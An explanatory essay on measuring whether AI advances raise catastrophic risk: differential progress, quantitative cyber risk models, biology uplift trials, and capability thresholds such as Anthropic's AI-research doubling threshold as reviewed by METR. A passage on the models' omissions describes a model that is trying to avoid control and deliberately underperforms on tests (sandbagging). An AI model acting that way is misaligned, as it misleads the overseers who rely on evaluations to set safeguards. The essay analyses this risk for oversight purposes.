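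Some researchers want safety research to aim for differential progress, which means improving safety more than general progress would have anyway. In image recognition, more accurate models also tend to be better at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in their training data. A new technique therefore counts as differential progress only if it makes a model better at detecting anomalies than you would expect from its accuracy. More cautious researchers can look for techniques that improve safety while leaving general capabilities almost unchanged.

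The X-Risk Sheet has 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own papers. Some are about how the work would reduce existential risk, either directly or indirectly, for example through a better safety culture, and whether the results depend on strong assumptions or on reliable human supervision. Others are about how the work improves safety more than capabilities, and whether it contributes to general skills such as planning, reasoning or efficiency. Another is how the work could hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks.

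Hendrycks and Mazeika loosely describe the goal as a better "safety-capabilities ratio". The phrase is a useful slogan, but nobody can calculate the ratio because neither quantity has a scale with a true zero. A better balance between safety and capabilities also doesn't guarantee less risk. If a technique makes a model far more dangerous and the model's safeguards improve slightly more than usual for such a model, the balance is better but the total risk may still be higher.

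They also answer the argument that a well-meaning company should race to build powerful AI before its less careful rivals. They doubt that any company could reliably keep a large lead, and think that extra resources might reduce risk more if used for safety research. These doubts weaken the case for racing but don't show that it is always worse, because that depends on what the rivals would do.

### What would have happened otherwise

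That dependence is the most serious problem for any claim about the causal effect of an advance. A researcher can measure how a technique changes two test scores, but not what would have happened if nobody had published it.

The risk added by publishing a technique depends on how much sooner it becomes available as a result. Suppose a technique adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe in every year that it is available. If a rival would have published it three months later, publishing it now adds about 0.1 points. If nobody else would have found it for ten years, publishing it now adds about 4 points, or 40 times as much. Researchers seldom know which case is closer to the truth, and they have an incentive to believe that a rival would soon have published it.

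An argument of this kind appears in the example sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run their experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers sped up GPT-2 text generation in a popular software library, which also helps people who work on capabilities. According to the sheet, the marginal impact was low because other tools already offered similar speed. Counterfactual evidence is rarely stronger than this, since anyone can check whether those tools existed. A claim that someone else would soon have invented the same thing is much weaker evidence.

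Five laboratories could each conclude that publishing an advance has almost no effect because one of the others would publish it anyway, even if together they bring a dangerous capability forward by years. A decision about the whole field, such as a rule that binds all five, should therefore be based on a comparison with a world where none of them publishes.

Researchers can rely less on the counterfactual by choosing work that is unlikely to add to capabilities in any case. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it, seems to qualify, because the original method made image classifiers harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images and much more expensive to train. However, according to the sheet, later work on adversarial training improved the overall performance of some language models. A safety technique also reduces risk only if developers use it, and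 when Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote, these drawbacks had kept developers from using adversarial training for most image classifiers in real use.

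## Models that turn capability scores into expected harm

Quantitative risk modelling writes down each step between the release of an AI model and the harm it might cause, and gives each step a number, so that critics can see which number they disagree with. People who revise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe after a new release usually leave those steps unstated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces quantitative risk modelling to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split the failure of a nuclear power plant into smaller events and estimated the probability of each.

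In December 2025, a team led by SaferAI, a nonprofit, published a version for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

### The six steps

The modeller first chooses a scenario, which consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. One example is a criminal group that holds small companies' data to ransom. The second step is to break the expected harm into factors:

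expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The third step is to use past incidents and industry data to estimate each factor as it would be if attackers got no real help from AI. For example, if 50 groups each make two attempts a year with a 5% chance of success, and each success does $20 million of damage, then 100 attempts lead to an expected five successes and $100 million of harm a year. The 5% may itself be the product of the chances of success at three stages of the attack, such as 50%, 40% and 25%.

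Next, the modeller chooses key risk indicators, the measurable quantities on which the estimate will depend. These could come from benchmarks, uplift studies, incident reports or red-teaming (experts trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model). Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because they are cheap to run on every new AI model, whereas an uplift study covers only the models it tested and soon goes out of date.

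The fifth step is to ask experts how AI would change each factor. They see a benchmark task and imagine an AI model that can reliably solve that task and every easier one, but usually fails at harder ones. Then they estimate, for instance, the chance that a criminal group with full access to this model would get through the third stage of the attack. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve relating benchmark performance to risk.

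Suppose the experts conclude that a certain score would raise attempts from 2 to 3 a year and the chance of success at the third stage from 25% to 40%. The overall chance of success rises to 8%, and the expected harm is 50 × 3 × 0.08 × $20 million, or $240 million. Expected harm grows 2.4-fold because attempts rise 1.5-fold, the chance of success rises 1.6-fold, and the two increases multiply.

The last step is to combine the experts' answers by simulation. For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer fits a probability distribution to these answers, then draws a value for every factor and calculates the harm, repeating the draw and calculation many times.

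Each draw takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes nothing, while another expects 6 attempts a year with a 20% chance of success. Their estimates of harm are $100 million and $1.2 billion, which average $650 million. If the computer instead chose an expert separately for each value, the average would fall to $500 million, and half the draws would pair one expert's number of attempts with the other's chance of success, a combination neither expert believes in. The second expert accounts for over 90% of the $650 million average, which shows how much one pessimist can affect the result.

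### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Some of the same researchers ran a pilot in early 2025, in which they asked experts to translate performance on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, into a value for a single risk factor. The December study covers whole attacks. The team picked nine scenarios from 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others include data theft, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

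The team considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. One was Cybench, which lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, a ready-made measure of difficulty. The other was BountyBench, which tests whether AI models can find, exploit or fix 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to report.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached took part. They made estimates privately, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. That scenario has ten factors, so each person had to give about 50 sets of estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

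The risk models estimate expected harm without AI and at two levels of AI capability. The first level is the best available in October 2025, when the top scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second is an AI model that can do nearly every task on both benchmarks. At the October 2025 level, expected harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. At the second level, the estimates were significantly higher still.

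Amateur phishing had the largest increase at the October 2025 level, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at researching victims and writing personalized emails. That is plausible, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests those skills. The largest estimated effect of current AI therefore comes from a scenario where the key risk indicators are only loosely related to what the attacker does.

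In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the harm. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also attribute the result to a flaw in the estimates. Suppose an attack usually does $1 million of damage but has a 10% chance of doing $100 million, so the average is $10.9 million. If a simulated expert replaces this lopsided range with a narrow one around $2 million, the average falls by more than 80%, even though the typical attack does more damage.

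The team used Shapley values to measure how much each factor contributed to the increase in risk. When risk is a simple product of factors, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of its fold increase. In the $240 million example, attempts rose 1.5-fold and the chance of success rose 1.6-fold, so attempts account for 46% of the increase and success for 54%. In the real risk models, the largest contributor varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Among the stages of an attack, AI tended to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and doing the final damage.

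### How uncertain the estimates are

The team could compare human experts with simulated ones for small-company ransomware. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human estimate of total uplift was in places more than ten times the simulated one. If the same bias affects the other scenarios, the results for those scenarios are far too low.

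The human experts also disagreed among themselves, and their estimates of quantities diverged more as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave the same answer for every task, and another gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

The problem has since become more pressing, because AI models have moved towards the capability levels on which the experts disagreed most. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview now succeeds 73% of the time on a separate set of expert-level hacking puzzles that no AI model could complete before April 2025. Jackson and colleagues, including several members of the December team, held a workshop with 22 experts and published a list of unsolved problems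 in September 2026, but they gave no new estimates.

Records of actual attacks could be used to check the models' predictions. The December risk models predict that once AI masters BountyBench, each ransomware group will launch substantially more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. But it would be hard to attribute the increase to AI, because AI and crime are both changing quickly.

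The absence of a disaster is a much weaker test, because losses could double without anything that looks like a catastrophe. Epoch AI notes that some people play down Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 has similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe.

### Novices in the laboratory

In biology, researchers can test the link between scores and harm more directly, by watching beginners try to do the work. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anyone using that benchmark as a key risk indicator might have expected AI to help beginners a great deal.

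*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Participants spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus.

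*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices who worked only on computers, some for up to 13 hours on a task. The two studies used AI models of about the same age.

| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-based tasks overall | about 5% | over 17% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
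| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

On the virology questions, novices with AI outscored experts with only the internet, who scored 22.2%. Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI overall, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers rose about 3.4-fold. Part of the study alternated people between conditions instead of assigning them at random.

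In the laboratory, AI made no statistically significant difference to the main result, but the trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without AI and four with it. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost two-thirds of the time.

Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Together the results suggest a modest benefit, much smaller than seemed likely from the benchmark scores.

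One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may also be unable to tell good advice from bad. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often did better than novices using them.

A third explanation is that the advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on stage. But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable plan on their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may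 have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

The people with workable plans may already have been more able, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to how much current models would help, and a new trial could well find a larger effect. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running trials every six months to check what benchmark scores mean, but warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effects outside them.

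### From a trial result to the risk of an outbreak

The laboratory trial also tested the kind of expert judgement that quantitative risk models depend on. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest from the true success rates, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

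A risk model mainly needs the ratio between the two rates, and the virologists' estimates of that ratio look better. Their medians imply that AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.3, which is what Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis suggests for the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The groups are too small and the true effect too uncertain to show who is better at estimating uplift, but the comparison does show that someone can be badly wrong about a baseline and still make a reasonable estimate of how much AI changes it.

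The forecasters also estimated the chance that in 2028 people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

They then estimated the outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial with newer AI models went differently. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did.

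A fivefold rise in novices' success would therefore little more than double the risk. The three answers lie close to a straight line that starts at about 0.2% when no novices succeed, which suggests that two-thirds of the present risk doesn't come from novices. That makes sense, because skilled people and laboratory accidents can also cause outbreaks. A risk model that covered only novice attackers and multiplied its factors would show harm rising fivefold. That might be right for attacks by novices, but it would greatly exaggerate the increase in total risk.

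### What the risk models leave out

Defenders can benefit from AI too, but the cybersecurity risk models assume that defenders' behaviour stays the same. Murray and colleagues respond that attackers will probably adopt AI faster, and that later versions of the risk models could include defenders. Attackers may keep that lead for a year or so after a release, but the estimates will be too high wherever defenders catch up.

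Other omissions tend to make the estimates of harm too low. The risk models treat the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent, although easier crimes should attract more criminals. In the earlier example, if the higher success rate drew in another 25 groups, the expected harm would rise from $240 million to $360 million. Murray and colleagues accept this criticism and say they left out such links to keep the calculations manageable.

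A simpler approach might be to ask experts for the total harm directly, since they could then take all these reactions into account. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a question too finely can miss routes to harm that an expert would have considered without being asked. They prefer a moderate split because narrow questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from. Asking the same experts for both kinds of estimate would show how much the choice of method affects the result.

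The nine scenarios also lean towards attacks that have happened before. The team argues that wholly new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but a catastrophe is likely to come from a new kind of attack. Expected yearly damage also does not distinguish frequent small losses from a rare enormous one. Twelve attacks a year that cost $20 million each have the same expected harm as a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $240 billion. Murray and colleagues warn that their method handles such extremes badly and recommend modelling them separately.

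The approach fits loss of control least well. AI systems have never escaped human control on a large scale, so there is no baseline to use, and nobody can list in advance all the ways it might happen. Jackson and colleagues say that advanced AI in general has this problem of unforeseeable failures, whereas traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers can identify most failures beforehand. Murray and colleagues still think their method could be extended to loss of control, because it also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm.

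A criminal group can't lower an AI model's benchmark score, but a model that was trying to avoid control might deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can also underestimate a model by accident if they give it poor instructions or tools. Either error would make every risk model that uses the score too optimistic. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such an error would matter more than any other parameter if they added it to their risk models.

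## Thresholds that decide when an advance matters

A developer that has estimated a model's expected harm still has to decide how much harm is too much. Many developers therefore choose a threshold in advance and promise to act if a model crosses it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says that crossing a threshold leads to closer inspection of the model and in some cases to stronger safeguards. A company that sets the threshold before it sees the results will find it harder to dismiss an inconvenient result later.

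### Capability or risk

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm. A developer might decide that no model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people.

The case for risk thresholds is that they are defined by harm, which is what people want to prevent. An ability that is dangerous one year may be nearly harmless the next, because hospitals have stockpiled a vaccine or attackers already have an equally good model. A risk threshold accounts for such changes and for the developer's safeguards. It also lets a government hold very different dangers to the same standard.

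Some industries already work this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. At that rate, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have one such failure about every 20 years. Aircraft makers can show that they meet the limit by testing their parts and studying decades of flights.

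AI developers have no such record. When Murray and colleagues asked human and simulated experts about one kind of ransomware attack, the experts' estimates of AI's effect differed in places by more than a factor of ten. If the limit lay between those estimates, the choice of expert would decide whether a developer could release its model, and the developer would have a financial reason to prefer the lower estimate.

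Capability thresholds are easier to apply because a developer can test for an ability before release, and outsiders can sometimes repeat the test. Their weakness is that they assume a given ability corresponds to a given amount of harm.

Risk thresholds and capability thresholds can work together. Suppose a risk model implies that the 1-in-10,000 limit is reached when 20% of novices can complete a laboratory process with a model's help. The developer can make 20% its capability threshold and base its decisions on trial results. The shaky risk estimate then affects only where the threshold is set, and critics have time to examine it before any release depends on it. But the developer has to change the threshold when the evidence about harm changes. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) noted in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remains unclear which specific thresholds would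 be appropriate.

### What the frameworks use

Developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares their frameworks, as they stood in late 2025, with the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI's framework from April 2025 has "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework from September 2025 lists "critical capability levels" in similar areas.

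Both companies have thresholds for the automation of AI research, since it could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes producing a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind has a level for progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, but doesn't specify by how much. An advance that doubled the pace of progress might meet Google DeepMind's threshold but would fall well short of OpenAI's.

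The EU's code requires companies that sign it to set clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and to explain how these guide their decisions. It lets companies define the thresholds mainly by capability and add risk estimates if they wish.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original version required a set of safeguards for each capability level, and that the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with regular reports that estimate the risk from its models, and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. The policy still contains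 capability thresholds, but the consequences of crossing one are less automatic than before.

### A small step across the line

Harm usually rises gradually with capability, but the response to a threshold comes all at once. Suppose a company will add safeguards when AI progress reaches twice its old pace. A rise from 1.9 to 2.1 times the old pace triggers them. A rise from 1 to 1.8 doesn't, and neither does a rise from 2.5 to 5, unless the company has also set a higher threshold. Only the smallest of these three advances is significant in the sense of changing a decision, though it probably adds the least danger.

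Measurement error matters more near a threshold. An estimate that is 10% too low still leads to the right decision if the true pace is 1.1, but if the true pace is 2.1, the estimate falls below the threshold and the company does nothing when it should act. A company can reduce this effect by setting several thresholds with a modest response at each, so that no single error does much harm.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

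The current version of the policy is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions for meeting it:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities as a whole to advance at double the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
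- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

Version 3.0 described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took that to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is much harder because progress also depends on computing power.

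The choice of baseline matters almost as much. The record on Epoch AI's index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards, so a threshold of twice the baseline would be about 17 points a year using the earlier rate and 31 using the later one. Measured against the earlier rate, the pace of progress had nearly doubled by 2025, when AI was doing little of the research. Using the fastest rate from before AI contributed much to research avoids that problem, but it requires deciding when that period ended.

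### The February risk report

Anthropic found its thresholds hard to apply even before it rewrote the policy. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research then in force, but said that such a conclusion was becoming harder to reach with confidence and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's February risk report argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown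 that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

A more basic objection was that the argument focused on full automation. AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, while people still did part of the work.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion from the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. Outsiders could check this only because the public had been using the model, so they can't do the same for a model that a company uses only internally.

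### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more direct access to the evidence the next time. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff examined internal benchmark scores, training data and staffing figures at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The table gives METR's estimates as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of them are based on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI.

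| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analytic choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| AECI, with all developers' models | 1.4× |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the overall uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Changing assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

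METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

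If the pace is exactly twice the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. That meets the threshold if AI has to produce only most of the doubling, but not if it has to produce all of it.

Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for the 80%, so outsiders have had to work with the public data. A November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so its speed-up may be the same one arriving later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a single jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well.

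If Anthropic's progress sped up because of a delayed benefit from reasoning models, it should settle at a new, steady pace, as OpenAI's did. If it sped up because AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace should keep rising. Telling these explanations apart could take another year of models, because AI's growing contribution might for a while only offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

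### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also reviewed Anthropic's public statements from August. The company's second risk report rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, so the company could no longer use them to show that its models fell short. Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

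The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used that version's figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about this. The figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and the interval in METR's later analysis ran from 21% below its estimate to 47% above. A measure that imprecise can't show whether the company was above or below the threshold.

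In Anthropic's defence, the private report also said that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These two findings are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

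Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with much of what METR had found. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but the size of the effect was hard to determine. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

Anthropic soon changed its position. In early November, it told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in another filing that it had met the threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this determination on the overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold,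 "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress.

### Where to put the safety margin

A noisy measure can set off a false alarm, which brings in burdensome safeguards before they are needed, or lead evaluators to miss that a model has crossed a threshold. The right margin depends on which mistake is worse.

Suppose that errors in the estimated pace follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about the spread that METR's 95% interval implies, and that we have no other evidence about the pace. If the estimate is 1.9, there is then a little under a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. If missing a real doubling is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the chance of a doubling exceeds 10%, which happens at an estimate of about 1.6. If a false alarm is nine times as bad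 as missing a real doubling, the company should wait for a 90% chance, which requires an estimate of about 2.5.

The stated threshold is 2 in both cases, but the levels that would trigger action differ widely. Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 with an earlier model, according to Mowshowitz. A cautious company with similar uncertainty would have acted then. So the policy needs to specify both the threshold and how sure the company must be.

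Anthropic once had an explicit safety margin. Its 2023 policy called for tests that would give warning before a model reached a dangerous level, even if the company scaled up its next model sixfold. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques couldn't support such confident predictions, and that in one area it hadn't designed its tests to establish the margin. The EU's code of practice also requires a safety margin, but lets each company decide its size.

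Developers can also leave a margin by taking the required precautions without waiting for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4.5. Its policy at the time required a detailed case about the risks from misaligned models (those pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) once a model crossed the threshold for AI research. The company committed to writing similar reports for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it had crossed that threshold. This approach works well for precautions that take little effort, such as a report, but it is a harder choice when the precaution is to halt development.

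Thresholds based on speed also take time to apply, because researchers need several models, released over many months, to estimate the pace of progress. If the pace doubles and researchers take six months to confirm it, the company will have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate by then. Counting expected progress reduces the delay but relies more on forecasters' judgement.

### Who decides

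Anthropic wrote the threshold, gathered the data, made the official determination and decided how much of the evidence the public could see. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could disclose that there were redactions. But Anthropic had removed so much of the key evidence that, METR said, readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

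It is hard to guess from Anthropic's incentives alone whether its estimates are too high or too low. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. Investors may like a company whose research is speeding up, but a declared safety threshold also invites regulation.

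McCandlish's argument for redaction has some merit, because publishing the methods behind the speed-up could help other companies reproduce it. That is a reason to restrict who sees the evidence, but it doesn't justify leaving the judgement to the company, because a government body could examine the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would be one way to begin.

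### Other signs of automated research

The doubling threshold depends on the result of research, and the result comes late. Researchers have proposed several indicators that could change sooner.

Staff can estimate how much faster AI makes them. In informal emoji polls at Anthropic in October, the average estimate for the most capable internal model was a speedup of about 12 times. METR considered this very loose evidence, and the programmers in its 2025 trial had misjudged even whether AI was helping them.

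"Serial labor acceleration" is a more precise version of the same idea. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration as AI help that the company would be equally happy to replace with technical employees who could each work four hours in every hour. The definition covers meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. According to the post, Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be providing that much help at the time.

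Cotra calculates how much faster methods must improve for overall AI progress to double in speed. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which get more out of the same compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speed-up.

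Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing power is fixed, the labour needed rises with the square of the rate of improvement, so Cotra's range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. Her best guess for the present is about 10 times as much labour, since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

That is close to the 12 from the staff polls, but far above the 2.5 that Kwa estimated in July, mainly from the amount of code Anthropic was producing. By Cotra's reasoning, a 2.5-fold gain would make methods improve about 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress would be only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the amount of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Either AI's help grew enormously between July and October, or something in the chain of estimates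 is wrong. A threshold that any single indicator could trigger would have been met some time ago, but one that required several indicators to agree would not yet have been clearly met.

Records of how companies use their models would depend less on opinion. METR used the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. If companies published these dates, outsiders could see how far internal models were ahead of public ones.

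The share of research that AI carries out without people could also be a warning sign. METR reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described early "signs of life". This share could stay near zero while AI greatly speeds up human researchers, a possibility that METR criticised the February report for overlooking. The share would be more useful for detecting the next stage, when research no longer has to wait for people.

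## Putting capability and risk measures together

Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold depended partly on whether one indicator was enough or several were needed. People face the same choice whenever they judge an advance by more than one measure. The choice is harder when the measures are as different as points on a capability index and a probability of catastrophe.

Consider three invented advances. The last column gives the change in the estimated chance of a catastrophe over ten years, in percentage points.

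| Advance | Gain on the capability index | Change in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | +0.01 |
| Q | 3 | +0.30 |
| R | 6 | −0.10 |

### Four ways to combine them

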